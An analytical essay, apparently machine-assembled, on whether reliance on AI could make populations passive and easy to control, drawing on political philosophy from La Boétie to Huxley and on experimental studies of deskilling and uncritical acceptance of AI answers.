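# Would a Passive, Easily Controlled Population Be a Catastrophic Risk?

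## What the worry about a passive population says

A passive population is one that lacks independent judgement or political action over the long term, whatever the cause. Political writers have worried about such populations since at least the sixteenth century, because people who neither judge for themselves nor act politically are easy to rule. Artificial intelligence has given the worry a new form, because systems that draft letters and summarise laws take over work that used to exercise people's judgement. The company or government that runs such a system can also shape what it produces.

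The worry is a chain of claims, any of which could be true while the next is false:

1. People hand over thinking to AI systems.
2. Their own judgement weakens from lack of use.
3. They accept what the systems tell them.
4. Someone who controls the systems uses that acceptance.
5. Comfort and distraction reduce people's wish to object.
6. Power collects in few hands and stays there.

Many ways of handing over thinking are unobjectionable. Cognitive offloading means passing part of a mental task to a tool or another person, as when someone writes a shopping list. Cognitive surrender goes further. It means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. Deference means accepting a source's judgement because it comes from that source. This is often sensible, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice, but it becomes dangerous when people keep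 accepting the judgement of an unreliable or dishonest source.

The last claim concerns power concentration, a shift of important decisions to a small group without effective checks. The claims depend on one another less than a numbered list suggests. Someone whose judgement is as sharp as ever can still accept an answer unchecked because checking is tedious. Comfort could weaken the wish to object even in a country without computers. A junta with enough soldiers can seize power over people who think clearly and hate it. Refuting one claim therefore does not necessarily answer the worry, and evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

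### Four conditions under one word

"Passive" can mean that people are unable to judge, unwilling to check, content, or without leverage. Leverage is the ability to give or withhold something that those in power need, such as work, taxes, military service or votes. A person can be in any one of these conditions without being in the others.

Take a dockworker who doesn't understand her pension fund's accounts well enough to judge them. She has asked three people to explain them, she is furious about the cuts, and her union can close the port. A tax inspector could find the mistake in a chatbot's summary of a new law in ten minutes but does not bother to look. He detests the government, which would struggle to collect its revenue without people like him. An engineer at a power station checks the official figures line by line and finds the errors, but still thinks life is good. She and her colleagues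 could black out the capital but have no wish to. An exile hates the regime at home and checks every claim it makes, but has no vote there, pays it no taxes and does no work that it needs.

The engineer lacks willingness to resist, meaning readiness to oppose those in power. The exile has plenty of willingness but no means to resist, so the regime has little to fear from him even though he is not passive in the ordinary sense. A population can therefore be easy to control without being passive, and it can be passive without being reliably easy to control. A contented workforce that could shut down the country, for example, is controllable only as long as it stays content.

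### What earlier writers thought the cause was

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550 when he was a French law student, Étienne de La Boétie asked how whole nations come to suffer under a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". The tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anybody else, and his spies, soldiers and money all come from his subjects. La Boétie argued that this gives them enormous power over him, which they don't use. They need not attack him, because if they stop supporting him he falls, like a statue whose pedestal has been pulled away.

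The first reason La Boétie gave was custom. One generation submits to force, but its children, born into servitude, think their condition is natural and obey without regret. Rulers then reinforce custom with entertainment. His example is Cyrus, the Persian king, who had captured the Lydian capital Sardis and then heard that the city had rebelled. Cyrus did not want to sack such a fine city or pay for an army to police it. He opened brothels, taverns and public games there, ordered the inhabitants to enjoy them, and never again had to use force against the Lydians. La Boétie thought most tyrants had the same purpose but did not declare it as openly.

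But La Boétie found the mainspring of domination in the people who live off it, and they are busy and ambitious rather than dulled or passive. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, until nearly as many people see an advantage in tyranny as would want liberty. La Boétie also allowed for a few people whom custom never tames. He wrote that under the Ottoman sultan such men remained ineffective, however many they were, because they did not know of one another. They had the judgement and the will to resist, but isolation kept them from combining whatever leverage they had.

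In *An Answer to the Question*, his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant traced people's passivity to the people themselves. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and held that people bring it on themselves when they lack courage rather than understanding. Most stay immature out of laziness and cowardice. They can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for diet: "I need not think, so long as I can pay." Guardians take advantage of this by warning their charges that it is dangerous to walk alone, although a few falls would teach anybody to do it. After long enough, people who have never had the chance to use their own understanding become, for the time being, really incapable of it.

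Kant was fairly hopeful about the public as a whole. He argued that some people, even among the public's guardians, will always think for themselves, and that a public free to argue in print will almost inevitably enlighten itself. He did not ask people to disobey. In his examples, an officer carries out an order and a citizen pays a tax, and both may publish their objections afterwards. Someone could therefore fully meet Kant's standard of independent judgement without ever resisting anything.

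In the part of *Democracy in America* published in 1840, Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had toured the United States, feared for democratic nations a despotism that would "degrade men without tormenting them". He thought it would grow out of equality and need neither a scheming tyrant nor cowardly subjects. People of similar and modest means live apart from each other, absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures, with no class or patron to stand by them. Meanwhile the central government takes on more of their affairs. It provides for their security, manages their main concerns and directs their industry, until little remains except to spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

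Elections continue under this mild despotism. Citizens leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it, consoled by having chosen. Tocqueville thought small matters did the real damage. People who must obey on a rare, important matter at least notice their servitude, whereas petty rules frustrate them every day without driving them to revolt, until they give up using their will. He doubted that people in that state could choose good rulers. He wrote of the central power as though it wanted its subjects to remain children, but the causes he named were equality, isolation and centralised administration, and he expected the rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants. He looked to voluntary associations, a free press, strong courts and elected local bodies for protection. He also doubted that the condition would last, calling a constitution with popular government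 at the top and tutelage everywhere below it a "short-lived monster" that would give way either to freer institutions or to a single master.

In *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932), the rulers control the population deliberately. To keep society stable, their World State breeds people for their jobs, conditions them as children and rations out a pleasant drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the state, explains that this control began with the public's consent after a Nine Years' War fought with anthrax bombs, when people were ready to let the authorities govern even their appetites: "Anything for a quiet life." The state sends those who still develop ideas of their own to live on islands, in what Mond calls the most interesting company in the world. This treatment is gentler than prison but removes them from society just as effectively.

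In a 1946 foreword, Huxley made the same case outside fiction. He argued that terror is inefficient, and that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule over "slaves who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". Such a state would first have to provide economic security, but people soon take security for granted, so its rulers would also need better techniques of suggestion, a science for fitting each person to the right post, a less harmful substitute for alcohol and, in the long run, eugenics. He thought governments would gain that much control because rapid technological change produces economic and social confusion, and they respond by centralising power. He had set the novel's utopia six hundred years ahead, but by 1946 he thought it might be only a century away. *Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958) describes a more ordinary danger, which would not require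 eugenics, in people who ask for "television and hamburgers" and would rather not have the responsibilities of liberty.

### Pacification, drift and enfeeblement

Pacification is passivity that someone brings about on purpose, by comfort, distraction or persuasion, as Cyrus did to keep a city quiet. Tocqueville's citizens drift into a similar state through arrangements that nobody designed to make them passive. Kant describes a mixture of the two, in which people are already lazy and their guardians exploit it.

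Anyone who claims that a population is being deliberately pacified should be able to say who is doing it, why, and how. If the claim is instead that people are drifting into passivity, it is enough to show that ordinary incentives push them that way, but this doesn't show that anyone is in charge of the result. Drift can still end in deliberate control, because someone could later exploit a population that became passive by accident.

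Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed the unplanned version, which they call enfeeblement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) lists it as a hazard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines it as a gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems.

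In Grey and Segerie's account, each act of delegation is reasonable on its own. Someone lets an assistant find the route, then remember the facts, then plan the household's money. Each task handed over leaves the person a little less practised and gives them a little more reason to hand over the next. Grey and Segerie seem most anxious about people losing the ability to recognise when the machine's advice is inappropriate, since a person without it can't notice that the delegation has gone too far. Organisations go through the same process under competitive pressure. When a bank or a hospital automates its decisions, the applicant or patient also loses the employee who might have exercised judgement on their behalf. Past a certain point, they argue, society may have dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible. They compare the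 result with the humans in the film *WALL-E*, whose machines do everything for them.

Grey and Segerie class enfeeblement as a systemic risk because it arises from the way AI fits into society, without anyone intending it or any system malfunctioning. They also allow that someone could deliberately exploit users' acceptance of AI. People who trust an AI system emotionally are more willing to follow its suggestions and disclose personal information, so a designer with interests of their own could steer them or harvest their data.

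The loss of leverage appears elsewhere in the chapter, in the discussion of mass unemployment. People whose labour nobody needs lose economic weight and then, the argument goes, political influence, even if they still think clearly. This is part of what other writers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could happen even if the population stayed alert and angry throughout.

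Michael Ignatieff, a historian and former leader of Canada's Liberal Party, came to the subject through a lecture he had to write. In *Democracy, AI and Cognitive Surrender*, Ignatieff (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot offered to write it for him. He typed in his name and the lecture's title, place and length, and ninety seconds later he had a plausible pastiche of everything he had written about democracy, including one sentence he rather liked. He admits that he threw the draft away partly because it made him sound worthy and boring. He is not sure he will do the same in six months, when the draft may make him sound fascinating.

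Ignatieff takes the term "cognitive surrender" from the psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who write that the user "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". He mainly fears losing the convention that speakers in a democratic debate claim their words as their own and answer for them. He says AI gives liars and foreign tyrants a powerful weapon, but he does not describe any of them engineering the surrender. His argument covers the early links of the chain and the harm they do to citizens' agency, but not a small group holding power permanently.

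Others start from politics. In Bianet's *In the shadow of the intelligent machine* (2026), Özgün Biçer asks who designs AI, for whom, and which social order it helps to reproduce; the subtitle includes the phrase "the construction of the obedient mind". *Don't Tread on Me*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, treats the loss of reasoning and the loss of democratic accountability as one process, which leaves the public unable to understand how power is used unless federal law prevents it. In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, the legal scholar Martha Minow describes two trends with separate origins. Strongmen are disabling the checks on their power while AI spreads through every part of society, and Minow argues that both trends diminish human capacities. In her account, public deference has a political source as well as a technical one, because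 authoritarian systems encourage it with or without AI.

### Governance risk and catastrophic risk

The Stimson Center's concern with accountability is about governance risk, the risk that institutions stop being accountable or stop correcting their errors, even if no disaster follows. Suppose a welfare office lets an AI system decide claims, the system wrongly refuses one in fifty, and the claimants assume it is right. Nobody appeals, so the fault goes unnoticed for years. The office has failed badly, but the country is otherwise peaceful and growing richer, so the failure is far from a catastrophe.

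Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if the harm would reach roughly a tenth or more of the world's population (about 800 million people) and spread over a wide area, but humanity could still recover. Their historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. They also include authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance, so a catastrophe need not involve mass death. They reserve "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

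Passivity can therefore count as a governance risk in one setting and as part of a catastrophe in another, depending on how many people it exposes to harm and whether they can still undo it. Tocqueville's mild despotism is a governance risk, because he expected it to collapse fairly soon. Kant also thought a public would recover if it had the freedom to argue. The World State in Huxley's novel, however, has lasted for centuries by conditioning most people and exiling the few dissenters to islands. Those who call passivity a catastrophic risk need to show that a population could no longer correct its rulers, and that the rulers' errors or cruelty would reach hundreds of millions of people, which is closer to Huxley's picture than to Tocqueville's.

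## Does relying on AI weaken people's own thinking?

Researchers can test the second claim in the chain, that judgement weakens from lack of use, more directly than most of the others. They give some people an AI system, take it away and see how those people manage without it. Several teams have done this, mostly with students, over periods from 15 minutes to a few weeks.

The simplest way AI help can weaken thinking is by reducing practice. Someone who copies down the answer to a sum learns little because they haven't worked it out. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that help also changes how hard work feels. When a machine finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and working unaided feels harder than it used to. They give up and ask for help sooner, and each request lowers the effort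 they expect to make a little further. People who seldom work without help also stop finding out what they can do, so they may abandon problems they could have solved.

### Three experiments in which the AI disappeared

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to work with or without an AI system. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the AI.

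In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fifteen fraction problems, starting with one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first twelve, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and neither skips nor mistakes affected their pay.

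The table shows the average share of the three final problems that each group solved and skipped in this experiment and the two that followed.

| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Fractions, after a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
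| 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 17-point gap in experiment 1 is probably inflated. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because such people apparently couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. It therefore removed people who were weak at fractions from the control group but left them in the AI group, which would have made the controls look better at the end even if using AI had no effect.

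Experiment 2 dealt with this by screening people at the start. Its 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got all three wrong. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI, in case losing a panel from the screen was enough to disrupt people's work. The gap in solving shrank to six points but was still larger than chance would easily explain, and a similar gap remained among people who had got all three easy problems right. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

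At the end of experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. The rest said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and skipped 5%.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does damage while asking for hints doesn't. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the controls, although both groups had spent the session in much the same way. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had done about equally well on the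 pretest, but it consisted of only three one-step sums and could easily have missed such differences.

Experiment 3 used reading problems instead of arithmetic. Each problem presented two short texts and asked how one text's author would respond to the other text. The 201 participants did five problems with or without AI, then three alone. The AI group scored 13 points lower on those last three and skipped more of them.

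I would be cautious about calling any of this a decline in ability.

 

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so part of each gap comes from people giving up rather than making mistakes. The control group had also spent the session practising while many in the AI group copied answers, so the AI group may have missed a warm-up rather than lost a skill. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the difference would have lasted even a few hours, or whether it would grow with daily use.

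### Practice and exams

School mathematics is a good place to look for lost practice, since most of the work is meant as practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, in *unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey, with four ninety-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which offered hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions.

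During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. After the students lost access, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the students without AI. The tutor's design removed nearly all of the harm, but the large gains during practice didn't visibly improve what students could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both tools were working well.

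*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result from an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, although that gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which might account for about a fifth of the first gain, but nobody broke them on the second.

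The Middlebury students mostly used AI to explain things. Only 9% of those who used it had it simply do the work. This group's essays earned much higher marks than the control group's at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI. These students also chose their own way of working, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same tool. They found six, and in four of them the students steered towards asking for explanations or making their own effort did better on later tests.

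They also pooled fourteen other trials that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. On average, the students with AI did better by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past seven or eight others in a class of a hundred. The Turkish result for GPT Base is a loss of the same size. Many of the trials tested carefully designed tools or lessons, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when teenagers use a chatbot on their own. The wider literature also needs careful reading. The technology magazine Computing, in *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, reports the retraction of a widely cited analysis of 51 studies that had found large benefits.

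### What students do when nobody assigns the tool

The Middlebury experiment held study time roughly constant, but outside an experiment, students can stop studying earlier when AI saves them time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines this using up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. About 80% of them had started using AI by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in each of these students' scores after the first month of use with the change over the same period among students who never started.

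Among students who used AI, homework scores rose by 18% and the time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years of material, fell by 24% and 18% respectively among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Most of the decline was among students who finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users and got high marks on it, then did badly on the exams. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam scores.

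Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates. Some might have started using AI because they had lost interest in school, and would have done worse anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that users and non-users had nearly identical scores before adoption, and that only five students in the sample had so large a fall over six months without using AI. The size of the effect is still puzzling, because the homework time saved was only 5 or 6% of a student's weekly study time. The researchers suggest that homework is unusually effective practice and that these students probably handed over other schoolwork to AI too, but they did not observe this.

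The essay *the 50 percent problem*, by a critic of AI in education, treats the study as evidence that AI is fundamentally harmful to learning. It rejects the more hopeful reading, that AI is harmless for students who keep spending enough time on homework, because hardly any did. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, and each did so in only one month. This is a good objection if the question is what a whole population will do when left to itself. But the title overstates the finding. Half of the students who had used AI for more than five months were handing over their homework completely, not half of all students. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

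Records from a mathematics platform also suggest that relying on AI weakens students' thinking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) covers the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the share of word problems that students answered correctly on supervised tests fell from about 80% before ChatGPT to about 60%. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot. Performance did not decline on graphing problems, which are harder to enter, so a general loss of mathematical skill after the pandemic does not explain the drop well.

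Few randomised trials have waited longer than a week or two before testing people. In one that did, by André Barcaui, Brazilian business students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower on a test about six weeks later than students who had studied without it. The blog post *the word permanent isnt in the paper* (2026) notes that the trial covered one course at one university, and that a single later test cannot show whether a loss is permanent. *The Cognitive Divergence* (March 2026) reported that no study had yet followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their capacity for attention or composition. The Chinese records come closest to covering that long a period, but they measure how much of the syllabus students have learned rather than these capacities.

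### Doctors, survey respondents and essay writers

Adults who already have a skill might be expected to keep it.

The best-known evidence that relying on AI may weaken people's own skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments by an international panel, cites a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%.

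Budzyń and colleagues suspect that over-reliance on AI is the cause. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, describes such over-reliance as leaving clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they make decisions alone. Budzyń and colleagues may be right, but they compared two periods rather than running a trial, so the patients or the workload could have changed in between. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the doctors had become worse at recognizing growths or were looking less carefully, and the second would be much easier to reverse.

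Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people in Britain, *AI Tools in Society*, found that heavier users of AI tended to score lower on critical thinking and to offload more of their thinking. That may be because people who dislike hard thinking are keener on AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews such evidence, including surveys of office workers and Chinese university students, and concludes that it does not establish a decline in skill.

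*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, received far more attention than a study of 54 people warranted. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had trouble recalling what they had written. Less mental activity is expected during an easier task and is not evidence of lasting harm. The more interesting result came from a later session, in which 18 participants swapped conditions and the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity when they wrote alone. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers in Australia, objected that the comparison group had already practised writing alone three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time.

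Experiments on adults at work give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones, presumably because the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft, while the junior lawyers had less to compare it with.

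### The comparison with writing, calculators and search engines

People have had similar worries about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the god who invented writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks instead of memory. He was probably right about memory, since few educated people can now recite an epic. But writing also let people compare long arguments side by side and correct them over generations, and that benefit outweighed the loss. Calculators have presumably made people slower at long division. Search engines may have changed memory too. In experiments that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011, people remembered less of the information that they expected to be able to look up later.

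These examples show that losing a skill can be worthwhile, but not that it always is. People using a calculator still have to work out what to calculate, and people using a search engine still have to read and compare the results. A chatbot can do those parts too. Liu and colleagues also stress the order in which people learn things. An adult who stops doing fractions by hand loses little, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra.

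The effort a tool saves can go into something better. Some of it did at Middlebury, where students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. In the Chinese county, exam scores fell in all nine subjects, so if students used their spare time well, they spent it on something the exams didn't cover. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people used AI more when requests were cheaper, and that those who requested it did worse after it was gone. The paper concludes that how much independent thinking people keep doing may matter more than whether they use AI at all. Chatbot design could help people keep thinking for themselves, as GPT Tutor's did, but only if the companies selling chatbots want users to do some of the work.

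Losing a skill also doesn't necessarily mean losing control of one's life. A driver who can no longer read a map still decides where to go. People have always depended on plumbers, accountants and surgeons, and they remain free as long as they can choose their own goals, notice when the help is bad and go elsewhere. Forgetting how to multiply fractions doesn't threaten those abilities. The most important of them is noticing when the help is bad, and losing it was Grey and Segerie's main worry about enfeeblement. That ability is hard to keep after losing the skill it depends on. A doctor who can no longer spot growths herself will struggle to catch the ones that the software misses.

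Persistence matters more than arithmetic here because people need it for nearly everything, including appealing against a wrong decision or reading a contract to the end. If AI made people give up sooner in general, they would lose some control over their lives even if they kept every particular skill. The evidence that AI does this is thin. The largest of the three experiments found no overall effect on skipping, and the people who skipped were online participants with nothing to gain from solving another fraction problem. People may behave quite differently when something important is at stake, such as their disability benefit.

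### From fractions to politics

Questions about fractions and bowel growths have right answers, and a student or doctor can often find out fairly soon whether they got them. Political judgement is rarely like that. A voter choosing between higher pensions and lower taxes has to weigh facts against values, may wait years for the consequences, and even then can't be sure what caused them. Few people have ever made these judgements alone. They take cues from parties, newspapers, unions and friends, so the fair comparison is between a citizen who asks a chatbot and one who asks a friend. If the chatbot explains a budget better than the friend does, its user may come to understand politics better, much as the Middlebury students learned more about carbon capture.

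The nearest evidence comes from the reading experiment. Two of its three final problems concerned public policy: whether a bus lane makes commuters worse off, and whether libraries should stop charging late fees. Participants had to work out how one set of researchers would answer another's findings, which is part of following a political argument. Those who had just lost access to AI did worse. But participants had both texts in front of them, four answers to choose from, and probably no strong feelings about library fines. In a real dispute, citizens have to find the arguments, decide whom to believe, and cope with wanting one side to be right.

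In China, Politics was among the school subjects with the largest losses, but a student who fails to learn the official syllabus doesn't necessarily become easier to govern. To test properly whether relying on AI makes people easier to govern, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to rely on it for news and public affairs for months. They would then check whether those people, without AI, were worse at spotting a minister's false claims or less inclined to try.

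## Do people accept AI answers without checking them?

The third claim in the chain is that people accept what AI systems tell them. They may do so even when their own judgement is as good as ever, like the tax inspector who doesn't check a chatbot's summary. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments could not test this, because copying their AI's answers was safe. Other researchers have deliberately given people an assistant that gave wrong answers, and counted how often they accepted them.

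### Why fluent answers escape scrutiny

Hesitation is a useful clue that a person may be wrong. A colleague who isn't sure of a date, for example, usually hedges or offers to look it up, so the listener knows to check. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, without giving the reader that clue.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from the common division of thinking into quick intuition and slow deliberation. Doubt normally prompts people to switch from intuition to deliberation. Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident answer from a machine weakens that doubt, so deliberation never starts. A chatbot's humanlike manner might add to the effect, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

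People may accept AI answers simply because they trust AI, or because having an answer to hand makes it feel easier to commit to one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, list both explanations alongside fluency and do not choose between them. They also note that a web search may turn up sources that disagree, which gives the reader a reason to pause, whereas a chatbot gives one decisive answer.

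People are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when an AI argues for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI contradict students on science and logic questions they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. A message that only stated the wrong answer persuaded 17% of the students, while a conversation of up to five minutes persuaded 42%. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations. It also reports that people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty in the first person, and rejected more wrong answers when the model cited sources.

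### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines long before chatbots, often in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own attention. It can lead a pilot to miss an engine fault because no alarm sounded (an error of omission), or to shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, although the gauges look normal (an error of commission). Shaw and Nave think cognitive surrender is broader than such errors, because someone who surrenders has stopped forming a judgement at all.

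A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 tax questions right, and its user would get 60 right alone. If she accepts every answer, she will get five wrong instead of 40, and checking them all might take her a weekend. Her trust is reasonable if she relies on the chatbot where it does well and stops when it starts to fail. She can also trust it too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on when people check what chatbots tell them, warns that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting incorrect advice.

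An experiment on over-reliance should therefore show that people accepted the AI's mistakes and that they either would have done better without its advice or kept accepting it after they had reason to know it was bad.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. In total, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

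A chatbot running GPT-4o was available beside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could ignore it, question it or overrule it.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was instructed to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was instructed to answer incorrectly, so people did worse with bad advice than with none. The table shows what people did with the chatbot's answers in each experiment.

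| Condition | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overruled wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 42.3% |

Across all the experiments, people accepted 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers. They overruled the rest, but still got the puzzle wrong in about a quarter of those cases.

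These percentages cover only the trials in which someone opened the chat, a limit that popular accounts tend to leave out. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, gives the first experiment's figure of 80%. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026), a blog post for software engineers, presents the pooled 73% as if it covered every trial in which the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the trials in which it would have misled them, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the trials in which the AI was wrong.

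Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who thinks "ten cents" and then reads "ten cents" in the chat was already wrong before seeing the chatbot's answer. The fall in correct answers is a better measure of the harm. It was 14 percentage points across all trials, or about 27 points per opened chat if the bad advice did no harm to people who never saw it. On that rough estimate, about one in four consultations with the faulty chatbot led someone to get a question wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

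The word "surrender" is also slightly stronger than the data support. Shaw and Nave counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but they did not observe what people were thinking. Some may have reasoned about the explanation, though badly, and found it convincing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* goes further beyond its data by treating the pattern in its mathematics records as surrender across a whole population.

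The results on confidence are more worrying than the errors, because people who feel sure have little reason to check an answer. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

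The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. It is unclear whether hurrying makes people less critical. The time limit hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers in this experiment, but the analysis of all three experiments together found that people were slightly more likely to accept the chatbot's answers uncritically under time pressure, though the result was barely statistically significant.

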